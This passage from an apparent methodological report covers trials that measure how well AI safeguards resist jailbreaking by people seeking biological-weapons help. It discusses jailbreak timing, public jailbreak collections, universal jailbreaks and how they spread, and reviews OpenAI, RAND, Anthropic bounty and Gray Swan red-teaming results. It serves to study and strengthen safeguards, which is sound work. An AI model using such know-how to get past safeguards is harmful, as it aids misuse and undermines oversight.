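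Suppose that novices are ten times slower than the slow group, with a median of 70 hours and a constant rate. Only 2% would get through in 2 hours and 8% in 8 hours, so an 8-hour trial would report a protective effect of 92%. After 40 hours, a third would have got through and the effect would be 67%. A short trial therefore reports a larger effect when novices are slower, but reveals less about people who would keep trying.

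Human hours are a weaker measure of effort when participants, whether experts or novices, automate their attacks. A program like the one described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) can send thousands of prompts while its operator does something else.

### One clock or two

Participants in the safeguarded arm have to get past the safeguards and do the task. A designer can set one time limit for both or a separate limit for each.

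When a single time limit covers both jailbreaking and the task, every hour spent on jailbreaking is an hour lost to the task. If a session lasts 8 hours and participants need 5 hours with a cooperative model to benefit from it, they have to jailbreak it in the first 3 hours, which 26% of the slow group would manage. The protective effect is then 74%. It would be 45% if participants had 8 hours for jailbreaking and then another 5 for the task. In general, for a session of T hours and a task that needs D of them, the effect is 1 − F(T − D), where F(t) is the share of participants who jailbreak the model within t hours.

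When jailbreaking and the biology task share one time limit, the measured protective effect can also exceed 100%. Participants who spend most of the session trying to jailbreak the model may do worse than people who went straight to a search engine. If 7% of them succeed, compared with 10% in the internet-only arm and 40% in the unrestricted arm, the protective effect is (40 − 7) / (40 − 10), or 110%. That figure fairly reflects the time safeguards waste for an attacker who has only one day. Few attackers have such a deadline, though, and one with another week would do the biology later.

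Separate time limits for evasion and the task remove this artificial competition, but they make the arms harder to compare. If the safeguarded arm gets 8 hours for evasion and 5 for the task, its members spend 13 hours on the trial while everyone else spends 5. They may be tired by the time they start the task, but they may also have learned some biology from the model's partial answers. Setting the evasion exercise on a different topic would limit that advantage, but a jailbreak found on one topic might fail on the other. A real attacker without a model could also spend all 13 hours reading. Giving the internet-only arm the extra time might raise its success rate and so reduce the uplift that the safeguards have to remove.

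Participants need to find a universal jailbreak only once, so a separate period for jailbreaking at the start suits that case. Otherwise, they have to keep jailbreaking the model as they work on the task. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reasons that someone making a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and that useful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if each turn needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would get worse results and the effort required would rise exponentially.

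"Exponentially" accurately describes only some of the burdens of jailbreaking. Total evasion time grows linearly with the number of requests, so 50 requests at 10 minutes each take a little over 8 hours. The chance of getting through every request at the first attempt does shrink exponentially. If it is 90% for each request, it is about 0.5% for all 50. (These figures are illustrative.) Retries can also take a lot of time. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex took about 10 hours to develop, but a person who had to enter up to 200 tries by hand for each request, at a minute each, could spend over 3 hours on one answer.

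When participants have to jailbreak the model repeatedly, a separate period for it at the start will miss most of the time it takes. Participants then need to be able to continue jailbreaking during the task, and the organisers need to count those hours separately, along with any hours lost to account bans.

The choice between one clock and separate clocks matters less as the trial gets longer. With 40 hours on one clock and a 5-hour task, the slow group has 35 hours for evasion. About 97% get past the safeguards, so the protective effect is about 3%, almost the same as the 2% with 40 hours for evasion alone. In a long trial, a designer may as well use one clock and give every arm the same total time. In a trial of a day or less, separate clocks are usually better, because the result under a single clock would largely reflect how long the task is.

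### One sitting or several weeks

Participants can't work usefully on jailbreaking for 40 hours in one sitting. If they spread those hours over four weeks, at 10 hours a week, they can rest, read and return with new ideas, which is closer to how a committed attacker works.

A single sitting still has advantages. Organisers can watch participants, keep the arms apart and make sure nobody in the internet-only arm opens a chatbot. Over several weeks, participants talk to each other and some drop out. A short session is reasonable when the attacker is a casual user or the question is whether a known attack still works, but it is a poor test of a safeguard that takes experts a working day to defeat.

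Calendar time matters separately from effort, because both jailbreaks and safeguards change from week to week. AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 ran from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would test it again, so the safeguards were harder to evade in August than in May. If a trial uses the live product over several weeks, its curve will reflect the developer's progress as well as the participants', which is another reason to keep the model fixed. The organisers should record the date of each success as well as the hours spent on it, because a new public jailbreak may appear partway through.

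Organisers can learn about long attempts without keeping everyone for 40 hours. They could give all 50 participants 8 hours, then randomly choose eight of those still blocked and pay them to continue for up to 32 more hours. This would take at most 656 hours, compared with up to 2,000 for the full trial. Seven or eight of the eight would get through in the slow group, and probably none would in the split group, so even this small sample could settle the question the two-hour session left open. The organisers would have to choose the people themselves, because volunteers would tend to be the most persistent participants or the ones who felt they were close to succeeding.

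### Participants who stop early

Some participants will give up before their time runs out. If they may leave whenever they like, the trial will miss any successes they would have had later, and counting those who leave as failures makes the safeguards look stronger.

Suppose that 20 people may work for two hours. Two get through in the first hour, six go home at the end of it, and three of the remaining 12 get through in the second hour. The simple count is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for censored data, calculates the share still blocked one step at a time. After the first hour it is 18 out of 20, or 90%. In the second hour, 9 of the 12 people still trying stay blocked, which is 75%. Multiplying the two gives 67.5%, so the estimated share who get through is 32.5%. (This example is invented too.)

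The method assumes that the people who left would have done about as well as those who stayed. In a jailbreaking trial they would probably have done worse, because people tend to leave when they are getting nowhere. The simple count errs in the opposite direction by assuming that none of the six would have succeeded. If all six had succeeded, the share would be 55%. A trial in which many people leave early should report the range from the simple count to this upper figure, since no statistical method can determine how those people would have done.

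Whether participants may stop early should depend on the type of attacker they represent. Casual users may give up after a few minutes, so forcing participants in that role to continue would spoil the test. Participants representing a determined amateur should keep going for the full period unless they want to withdraw from the study, which any participant must be free to do. Organisers can make staying easier by scheduling breaks and paying for all the hours offered. Paying for attendance doesn't guarantee effort, however, so time a participant spends on other things, such as reading the news, should not count as time spent trying.

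Participants also stop trying to jailbreak the model when they wrongly believe they have succeeded. If someone accepts a vague answer and starts on the biology, the time counted as jailbreaking ends too soon. The protocol therefore needs a definition of a successful jailbreak that doesn't depend on the participant's opinion, such as getting an answer that a grader would accept as useful for the task. AISI gives a related warning about its own figures: a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because compliance doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or accessible to a novice.

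### Reporting the whole curve

A trial should publish F(T) as a curve, plotting the share of participants who have got past the safeguards against hours spent on evasion. Unlike Clymer and colleagues' curves, which count the requests fulfilled for each red teamer, this curve counts participants, so it shows how protection weakens across a group.

Readers can apply the curve to the kind of attacker they are worried about. Suppose that half of would-be attackers give up after 2 hours, 30% after 8 hours and 20% after 40. Then 45% of them would succeed if they were as able as the slow group, and 24% if they resembled the split group. Someone who expects more persistent attackers can change the weights without running another trial. They couldn't do this if the organisers had published only the result at the end of the session.

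The number of people still trying should appear under the curve at regular intervals. A line that goes flat after 6 hours is weak evidence if only three participants were still trying by then. The curve should also stop where the data stop. Extending it requires an assumption about whether the people still blocked are slow or stuck, and the two invented groups show how much the result can depend on that assumption. A developer that wants to claim protection against an attacker who spends 40 hours needs some participants who tried for 40 hours.

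In a long trial, the early part of even a complete curve may understate what a hurried attacker could do. People who know they have 40 hours may spend the first two reading, whereas people with only two hours would try the quickest idea at once. If hurried attackers matter to the decision, the organisers can randomly assign some participants to a short deadline and plot their results separately.

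## Training participants and giving them public jailbreaks

A participant who starts with a list of published jailbreaks gets more out of eight hours of evasion time than one who starts without it. A protocol that fixes only the hours therefore leaves much of the effort unspecified, because it omits evasion support (the training, materials and expert help with jailbreaking that a trial gives its participants). Similarly, a red team's composition, instructions and number of attack rounds can all change what it finds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

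### Six levels of support

The levels below run from no help at all to a finished jailbreak, so each leaves less of the work to the participant.

Most participants given only the model and the task will behave like a casual user who stops at a refusal. Some may already know how to jailbreak, so the result will also depend on who signed up.

General prompting lessons teach people to ask clear questions, follow up and check the answers. This is training in elicitation and doesn't cover jailbreaking, so someone who has taken the lessons is no better prepared for a refusal than a casual user. If a write-up doesn't say this, readers may think the training covered refusals.

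Participants who represent amateurs who read up before trying a jailbreak can be given an explanation of how the safeguards behave, which might cover classifiers, weakened answers and account bans. Clymer and colleagues want red teamers to know at least as much about the safeguards as novice attackers will. If a developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards, testers who haven't seen it are at a disadvantage. If the explanation includes information that isn't public, participants represent attackers with inside knowledge, and the protocol should state this. Explaining the safeguards could also make them look stronger than they are, if participants take the explanation as a warning and give up early.

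Giving participants a collection of public jailbreaks compiled on a set date simulates a determined amateur who searches the web. Everyone gets the same material and doesn't have to search for it, which probably makes them somewhat faster than a real amateur. The main weakness is that the collection goes out of date. If organisers compile it in March and the developer has countered most of it by June, participants in a June trial will waste time on jailbreaks that no longer work, while a real attacker would look for newer ones. Clymer and colleagues want red teamers to find a newly posted jailbreak as quickly and easily as an attacker would, and no fixed list can meet that standard. Pairing an old model with a newer collection causes the opposite error of overstating an attacker's success.

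Patching can add hours to a participant's search for a working jailbreak. Suppose, for illustration, that a public collection has 40 jailbreaks, of which three still work, and that a participant tries them in random order at 15 minutes each. The first success comes after about 10 tries on average, or two and a half hours. If an update disables two of the three, the average rises to about 20 tries, or five hours. If it disables all three, the participant can spend 10 hours trying the whole collection without success. Organisers should therefore test every jailbreak on the exact version of the model used in the trial, before and after the trial, and publish how many worked but not the jailbreaks themselves. They should leave in the jailbreaks that fail, since an amateur wouldn't know which ones to skip.

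Participants who can call on an expert represent an amateur with a knowledgeable friend, or a small group that includes one jailbreaker. Their results depend heavily on the expert. An expert who dictates the next attempt, rather than explaining why the last one failed, is doing the jailbreaking for the participant. If a single expert serves 50 people and passes on whatever worked for the last caller, the trial has something closer to one independent result than to 50. The protocol should limit what experts may do and for how long, and divide the participants among several experts. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping red teams separate from the people who develop the safeguards, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. This is also a reason not to use the developer's own engineers as experts.

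Handing over a working jailbreak represents the amateur who buys or borrows one. The protective effect in this arm will usually be small, but it says nothing about how hard the safeguards are to defeat, since nobody in the arm had to defeat them. What the arm can measure is the quality of jailbroken help. If everyone gets through, the protective effect is 1 − q, where q is again the fraction of the full uplift that evaders receive. Suppose that this arm succeeds 34% of the time, compared with 10% for the internet-only arm and 40% for the unrestricted arm. Then q is 24/30, or 80%. (This example is invented too.)

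*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report which safeguards were active during a test and how the testers elicited the model's abilities. A trial of a safeguarded model should also report how much help participants got in evading the safeguards.

### What a four-hour lesson did in the Active Site trial

Some of the best evidence on brief training comes from a trial that did not involve jailbreaking. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site brought 153 novices into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues report that the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

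All participants took a four-hour lesson on language models before the organisers assigned them to groups. The lesson covered prompting, tools for reading images and documents, and ways to guard against invented answers. It was not specific to any vendor and used no examples from the study's tasks.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed it, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The models may have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

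Although the lesson had covered image tools, 40% of the participants with model access never uploaded an image for analysis. The true share may be lower, because the count leaves out Claude, whose records didn't include uploaded files. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success in cell culture.

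This is fair evidence that a short general lesson won't get all novices to use everything a model offers. It doesn't show that the lesson failed, because both groups took it. Without it, even fewer people might have tried images. The link between heavier use and success is also weak evidence that use helps, since participants chose how much to use the models and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Each standard deviation of extra use went with 39% higher odds of success, but the 95% interval runs from 29% lower to 173% higher.

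The trial provides no evidence about refusals, because its classifiers were off and its tasks were harmless. Its lesson was about using models well. Someone may never think of showing a model a photograph, even though the model would accept one, but a refusal is hard to miss and the same person might well try again after it. Adding a safeguarded arm would not have helped, because the group with models did slightly worse than the internet group on the main outcome. There was no measured uplift for safeguards to remove, so the formula for the protective effect would have produced a meaningless number.

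One critic of the trial argued that the lesson taught prompting in the abstract, when novices needed to see concrete uses, such as photographing an unfamiliar instrument and asking what it does. Hong and colleagues also suggest stronger and more frequent training, because effective use may take more skill than participants developed in four hours. One of the trial's organisers writes, in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), that trials like this measure the combination of a model's capability and people's ability to use it. If many participants are slow to learn, the result may understate what the model could do for people with more practice. The organiser is more cautious about images, and calls for more data on whether they help.

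The same critic objected that hourly pay doesn't select for people as motivated as a determined attacker, and proposed a meaningful bonus for completing the tasks. Participants did receive a bonus on top of their hourly pay, but for completing the protocol, which seems to mean staying to the end. In a trial with safeguards, a bonus for success would encourage people to persist after a refusal, but it would also give participants in the internet-only arm a reason to open a chatbot. Organisers who pay a success bonus should offer it in every arm and watch the internet-only arm more closely.

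### OpenAI's lesson on common jailbreaks

An older trial did teach its participants about jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the trial, which had 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. All completed five written tasks on the stages of creating a biological threat.

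The participants' training covered good prompting, some common public jailbreaks and the typical mistakes of language models. Participants also had a short session to try the models, during which they could ask questions of experts from OpenAI or its contractor, Gryphon Scientific.

The students used standard GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613), with its refusals in place. The experts used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly. OpenAI noted that the experts had less experience with language models than the students, and to make up for this it gave them a version they could use without knowing any jailbreaks.

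OpenAI observed that people with the standard version spent "a non-trivial amount of time" trying to get around its safeguards. Using a simple text search, it found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

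The students' smaller gain could be due to the refusals, but the students also knew less biology, so they may have asked worse questions or missed more of the model's errors. The 72% drop from 0.88 to 0.25 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much the refusals reduced uplift. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have needed a group of students with the research-only version. It would also have needed students who skipped the jailbreak lesson to find out whether the lesson made any difference.

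The study is a useful precedent for designing training, but its results are out of date. Getting around GPT-4's refusals in 2023 was a different problem from breaking the layered safeguards that later took AISI's experts hours to defeat.

### Randomising the support

Both trials gave everyone the same lesson, so neither can show what a lesson adds. A designer can measure this by splitting the safeguarded arm into several arms and randomly assigning participants to them. Participants in these arms would use the same model with the same safeguards for the same amount of time, but get different levels of support. Three levels would be practical: no support, a dated collection of public jailbreaks, and the same collection with an expert on call. With the internet-only and unrestricted arms, the trial would have five arms.

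A trial that tested several levels of jailbreaking support would report a protective effect for each, and readers could use the result for the level that fits the attacker they have in mind. If the effect barely changed between levels, the choice of support would matter less than designers fear.

The arms have to differ only in jailbreaking support. If the supported arms spend two hours learning about jailbreaks, the others should spend two hours on an unrelated lesson. Participants with different levels of support must also not exchange tips. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such spillovers as a threat to a trial's validity and advises researchers to choose the unit of randomisation accordingly. If participants share a room, researchers should therefore assign everyone in a session to the same level.

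The sample size depends on the difference that the trial has to detect. In the first worked example, 16% of the safeguarded arm succeeded when unprepared and 31% when prepared, which gave protective effects of 80% and 30%. To distinguish two success rates p1 and p2, each arm needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

people. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With 16% and 31%, the formula gives about 120 people in each arm, so five arms need about 600. Other assumptions give quite different totals:

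| Success rates to tell apart | Risk of a false alarm | People per arm | Five arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% and 31% | 5% | 120 | 600 |
| 16% and 31% | 5% shared among three comparisons | 160 | 800 |
| 16% and 31% | 0.5% | 206 | 1,030 |
| 16% and 22% | 5% | 670 | 3,350 |
| 5% and 10% | 5% | 430 | 2,150 |

The second row applies if the organisers want to compare every pair of support levels. The third uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims. In the fourth, support lowers the protective effect only from 80% to 60%, a difference that few trials would have the resources to detect.

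The last row shows how a trial can be too small if its tasks are harder than expected. Active Site planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on its core sequence, which would have made about 75 people per arm enough. The actual rates were around 6%, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the starting rates more accurately.

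Even if all the guesses are correct, a trial with 120 people per arm could show that support matters but wouldn't measure precisely how much protection remains at each level of support. The 95% interval around a protective effect of 80% would run from roughly 53% to 107%, and around an effect of 30% from about −5% to 65%.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 600 people would cost about $7.5 million. The real figure should be lower because, according to METR, most of the costs were fixed. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff the bigger obstacle. Space would also be a problem, because 600 people on Active Site's schedule would spend over 90,000 hours in the laboratory. A one-day written task would take the same 600 people 4,800 hours in total, so the five-arm design suits written tasks better.

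A designer could also use fewer participants by comparing only how many get past the safeguards, leaving out the biology. In the same worked example, 20% of one group and 70% of the other got past them, a difference that could be detected with fewer than 20 people per arm. A preliminary exercise could then test all six levels with about 120 people, as many as in a single arm of the full trial, and the designer could keep only the levels that made a difference. A smaller gap, such as 20% versus 40%, needs about 80 people per arm.

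### Teaching evasion on hazardous topics

A trial that teaches hundreds of people to get dangerous answers out of a model creates some of the risk it is meant to measure. Even with 100 participants, OpenAI worried in 2024 that each repetition of its study would expose a new group to information about biological threats, so it tried to expose as few people as it could without spoiling the study. A 600-person trial on hazardous questions would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

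OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. The experts worked under supervision at a secure site, without their phones. Screening like this is sensible, but it makes the participants less like attackers.

Institutional review boards, which approve research on people and are mainly concerned with protecting participants, oversaw both OpenAI's study and Active Site's. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study in which people tried to draw harmful output from models, offers some possible protections. Participants got full pay even if they stopped early, sessions lasted no more than 45 minutes, and a counselling psychologist monitored them for distress. The researchers didn't test which of these measures helped. Arguing with a chatbot about biology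 is probably less upsetting than reading stereotypes about oneself, but full pay for those who stop is still worth copying. Because it weakens the incentive to persist, trials would also need to offer a bonus for success.

Laboratory work adds physical risks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) advises organisers to observe participants directly while they attempt a protocol, for safety and to collect data.

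Jailbreaks found in a trial could also endanger people outside it. Active Site's advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results before authorising publication. A jailbreaking trial would need a similar group to decide who may see the successful jailbreaks and when to report them to the developer. Reporting them immediately is safest for the public, and it need not disrupt the trial if participants use a separate, unchanged copy of the model while the developer fixes the public version.

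### What harmless proxy tasks lose

Many of these problems are smaller if participants work on a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills. Active Site used a virus that doesn't cause disease, and kept its tasks biologically unconnected. OpenAI's tasks were about real threats, but each concerned a different agent and process, so the combined answers didn't explain how to make a weapon.

A harmless virus is a reasonable stand-in for testing whether novices can do the laboratory work, but a poor one for testing whether safeguards would stop them, because a well-designed filter should let harmless biology through. If the safeguards would stop 80% of participants on the real task but only 20% on the proxy, the trial would measure a protective effect of 20%, and the developer could reasonably object that this understates the real effect.

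The developer could make the safeguards block the proxy topic as if it were dangerous. Participants would then have to overcome refusals, without learning anything harmful. But a filter built for a trial may be much weaker than one the developer has spent months improving. And since AISI's jailbreaking times for a single model differed so much between topics, jailbreaking could take a very different amount of time on the real task than on the proxy.

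The evasion stage could also use real hazardous questions but hide the answers. Software would grade each answer and show the participant only whether it passed. Those who succeeded would go on to a harmless task with an unrestricted model. This tests the real safeguards and limits what participants learn about weapons, although they still learn how to jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, they can't learn from partial answers, but they get a reliable verdict on each attempt.

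Whatever the proxy, a small vetted team should compare it with the real task before the trial by asking the safeguarded model matched questions about both and recording how often it refuses. The team should also time a few jailbreaking attempts on each, since a model may refuse both equally often but take much less time to jailbreak on one. If the safeguards monitor for suspicious patterns across a user's requests, unconnected tasks need a further check, because five unrelated questions may look much less suspicious than five steps towards the same weapon.

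## Choosing between novices and expert red teamers

A collection of public jailbreaks helps someone who has used jailbreaks before more than it helps a beginner, so the same support can produce very different results depending on who takes part. Organisers can recruit novices, people with a track record of jailbreaking, or teams that combine jailbreakers with people who know the subject.

Trials with novices show what most users experience when a model refuses, and only these trials can measure the success rate of ordinary people working alone. But a group of novices can easily miss a weakness that someone else finds in the week after release, and once that person posts it online, other novices no longer need to find it themselves.

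Expert red teamers are better at finding weaknesses that others can later exploit. However, they often know more about models than about biology, and may not notice that an answer is wrong. This matters because some jailbreaks make a model worse at science. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks on a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would give about 25%.

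A team that also includes a biologist is harder to fool, but it represents a small group of attackers rather than a lone amateur. It also makes the trial more expensive, because 60 people in teams of three produce 20 results instead of 60.

### RAND's teams

RAND used mixed teams of this kind in 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three researchers, each of which planned an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone with experience of language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work.

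In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models with safeguards. All the teams received a two-page introduction to AI assistants that included guidance on jailbreaking. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for viability.

Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 12 teams, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the models may still have helped somewhat. The study also can't show how the refusals affected the scores, because no team had an unrestricted model.

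RAND added three teams to explore the effect of skill. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Their plans scored 1.25 and 2.12, the lowest and third-lowest of all 15. The third team was made up of skilled jailbreakers without biological or operational experience. RAND brought them in after seeing the original teams struggle to get useful help from the models. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest, and the next best scored 5.11.

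One team's result isn't enough to conclude that jailbreaking skill makes an attacker dangerous, and RAND didn't assess this team's plan in the same way as the others. The team started and finished late, so four experts scored its plan instead of eight. They also skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the jailbreakers in second place. Scores also varied widely among teams with the same tools, with the four original teams that used the first model scoring between 2.37 and 5.11.

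Mouton and colleagues at RAND also looked at how the jailbreakers had worked, and concluded that the jailbreakers' skill at jailbreaking did not influence the result. The jailbreakers had read the scientific literature carefully and didn't rely on the model for the main tactics of their plan.

The study is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaking, but it suggests that the make-up of a team can matter more than whether it has a model. Participants' own impressions can also be misleading. One of the original teams said it had obtained the information it needed from its model, yet its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the original 12. Mouton and colleagues think this model may have supplied errors that its users didn't check, but they couldn't confirm it.

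### Anthropic's bounty hunters

Anthropic has tested experts on a much larger scale, through bounty programmes that pay people for jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 800 applicants. Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken models before, and about 183 became active. They worked an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each.

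The red teamers had to find a universal jailbreak to get a protected model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail of one from an unrestricted model. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required answers to match the unrestricted model's detail, the most successful red teamer passed on six questions, even with all of that person's reports combined.

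These safeguards were stricter than a company could use, since they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. But the red teamers also had help that attackers would lack, because after submitting a report they usually learned which answers had passed and could try once more. Many of their best-scoring answers were less useful than the scores suggested, as they contained the expected keywords but not the instructions someone would need.

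Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, describes a public challenge in February 2025 with eight questions, all related to chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. But its chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count apparently leaves out everyone who failed it. If so, the success rate among everyone who tried was lower than 4 in 339 (about 1%).

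Cunningham and colleagues tested four further versions of the safeguards, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000.

| Safeguards tested | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prototype | 183 people, about 4,720 hours | None |
| Version in the public challenge | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One, plus one borderline case |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 queries | Four, after 27 hours on average |
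| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 226,000 queries | One, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper version with two stages | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty programme |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | None |

Cunningham and colleagues qualify the result for the two-stage version in a footnote. Expert red teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The programme's large group of paid and mostly experienced participants had missed them. If a trial with 50 novices had also found no universal jailbreak, that would have been very weak evidence that none existed.

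Red teamers also had too few successes against the newest versions for us to rank them. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it works on at least six of the eight questions. Red teamers found five of these in the two-stage version and one in the version for everyday use, but the everyday version received about a third as many queries. Even if it were no harder to jailbreak than the two-stage version, red teamers would have found one or none about half the time.

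Anthropic's way of counting participants also excludes casual users. In the first programme, Anthropic counted people as active only if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, so someone who gave up after one refusal doesn't appear in the results. This is sensible for a red team, but a trial that left out the same people would overstate how often its participants got past the safeguards.

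### How unevenly success is spread

The AI security company Gray Swan (2025) published results from a month-long competition that it ran with the UK's AI Security Institute. Thousands of people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models acting as agents to break rules, and about 62,000 of those attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The rules included keeping secrets and not misusing tools, so the results may not apply to biology.

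The ten best red teamers each had between 835 and 924 distinct successes. They were well under 1% of the entrants but had about 14% of all the successes and won about 31% of the $171,800 in prizes. The gap in skill may be even wider, because the top five all finished on exactly 924, which is 44 rules times 21 models. This suggests that they had broken everything that counted and could only compete on speed.

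Most people won nothing. Gray Swan paid 161 people, which would be 8% of the entrants if there were only 2,000 of them.

When skill is this concentrated, a small trial may by chance include no skilled jailbreakers. If they make up 5% of the population, for example, an arm of 20 people has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing none. If only skilled jailbreakers can get past the safeguards, and those who get through receive the full uplift, the true protective effect is 95%. But more than a third of trials would estimate it at 100%, and about a quarter would estimate it at 90% or less. An arm needs 59 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one skilled jailbreaker.

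Deliberately recruiting some skilled people is cheaper than relying on a large sample. The organisers would test everyone's jailbreaking skill first, then randomise skilled and unskilled people separately, splitting each group equally between the arms. Suppose the safeguarded arm has 40 unskilled people, of whom 10% get past the safeguards, and 10 skilled people, of whom 80% do. Then 12 of the 50 succeed, or 24%, but that figure depends on the proportion of skilled people recruited. In a population where 5% are skilled, the share would be 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 80%, or 13.5%. Reporting the two groups' results separately lets readers do this calculation for whatever mixture of attackers they have in mind. But with only 10 skilled people, the 80% would be a rough estimate.

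### When one person's jailbreak helps everyone

Even an average from a representative sample can mislead, because people share jailbreaks. In another invented example, each person who tries has a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of the others, and those who fail get no help from the model. A trial would on average measure a protective effect of 98%. But if 200 people try, there is about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) that at least one of them finds a jailbreak and could share it with the others.

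| People who try | Chance that at least one finds a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

The protective effect then depends on how far the jailbreak spreads before the developer fixes the weakness. If it reaches a tenth of would-be attackers, about 12% of them can use the model freely, and the effect falls to 88%. If it reaches half, the effect falls to 49%, even though the average trial participant was equally unsuccessful in both cases.

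Clymer and colleagues point out that the people who find and share jailbreaks need not be misusing the model themselves. Someone who posts a jailbreak to show off can therefore weaken the safeguards more than many determined amateurs working alone.

The calculation is too simple because it assumes that people's chances of success are independent. Many will try the same ideas, and sometimes there may be no jailbreak to find. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no universal jailbreak exists, and that each person has a 4% chance of finding one if it does. Each person's average chance of success is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 200 people succeeds is now only about 50%. Adding more people hardly changes that figure, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether the safeguards have a universal jailbreak at all.

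In Anthropic's public challenge, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak within a week. That is a rate of about 0.3%, although with a single success the true rate could be anywhere from under 0.01% to 1.6%. At 0.3%, a safeguarded arm of 50 equally able people with equal time would have about a 14% chance of finding such a jailbreak, so most trials of that size would end without one even though the system can be broken.

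### Recruiting and equipping a red team

A red team needs people who are likely to find any weaknesses in the safeguards. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case hires contractors for their skill and credentials in evading safeguards. It also runs a public bounty programme, which brings in a wider range of ideas.

Organisers have to invite more people than they need. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, only about 45% of those invited became active. At that rate, a team of 50 would need around 110 invitations. Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus grade written applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited the applicants with the highest scores. Checking ethics is a reasonable precaution when the job is to extract dangerous answers, but this selection process produces a team of unusually capable people who have passed a test that many attackers would fail.

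Clymer and colleagues also want red teamers to have no stake in the model's release. Someone who owns shares in the developer has a reason not to look too hard for a jailbreak that would delay the product. Red teamers may also get bored, so the developer in their example drops contractors who perform much worse than the others. That may keep a red team effective, but in a randomised trial, removing the weakest people from the safeguarded arm would raise its success rate and make it no longer comparable with the other arms.

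Red teamers in Clymer and colleagues' scheme may word requests as they like and use other AI models, paid online workers and a cash budget. They may also take the requests in any order, including easiest first. A real attacker would need the answers in the order the work requires, so letting red teamers choose the order tends to make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

A harder decision is how much to tell red teamers about whether their answers are right. Clymer and colleagues discuss three possibilities:

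| What red teamers learn | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| They don't see the correct answer and lose points for every wrong submission | Closest to a novice, who would waste time acting on bad information |
| They don't see the correct answer but can submit repeatedly without a penalty | Easier than a real attack, because the grader does the checking |
| They see the correct answer in advance | Easiest, because they can tell at once where the model is wrong |

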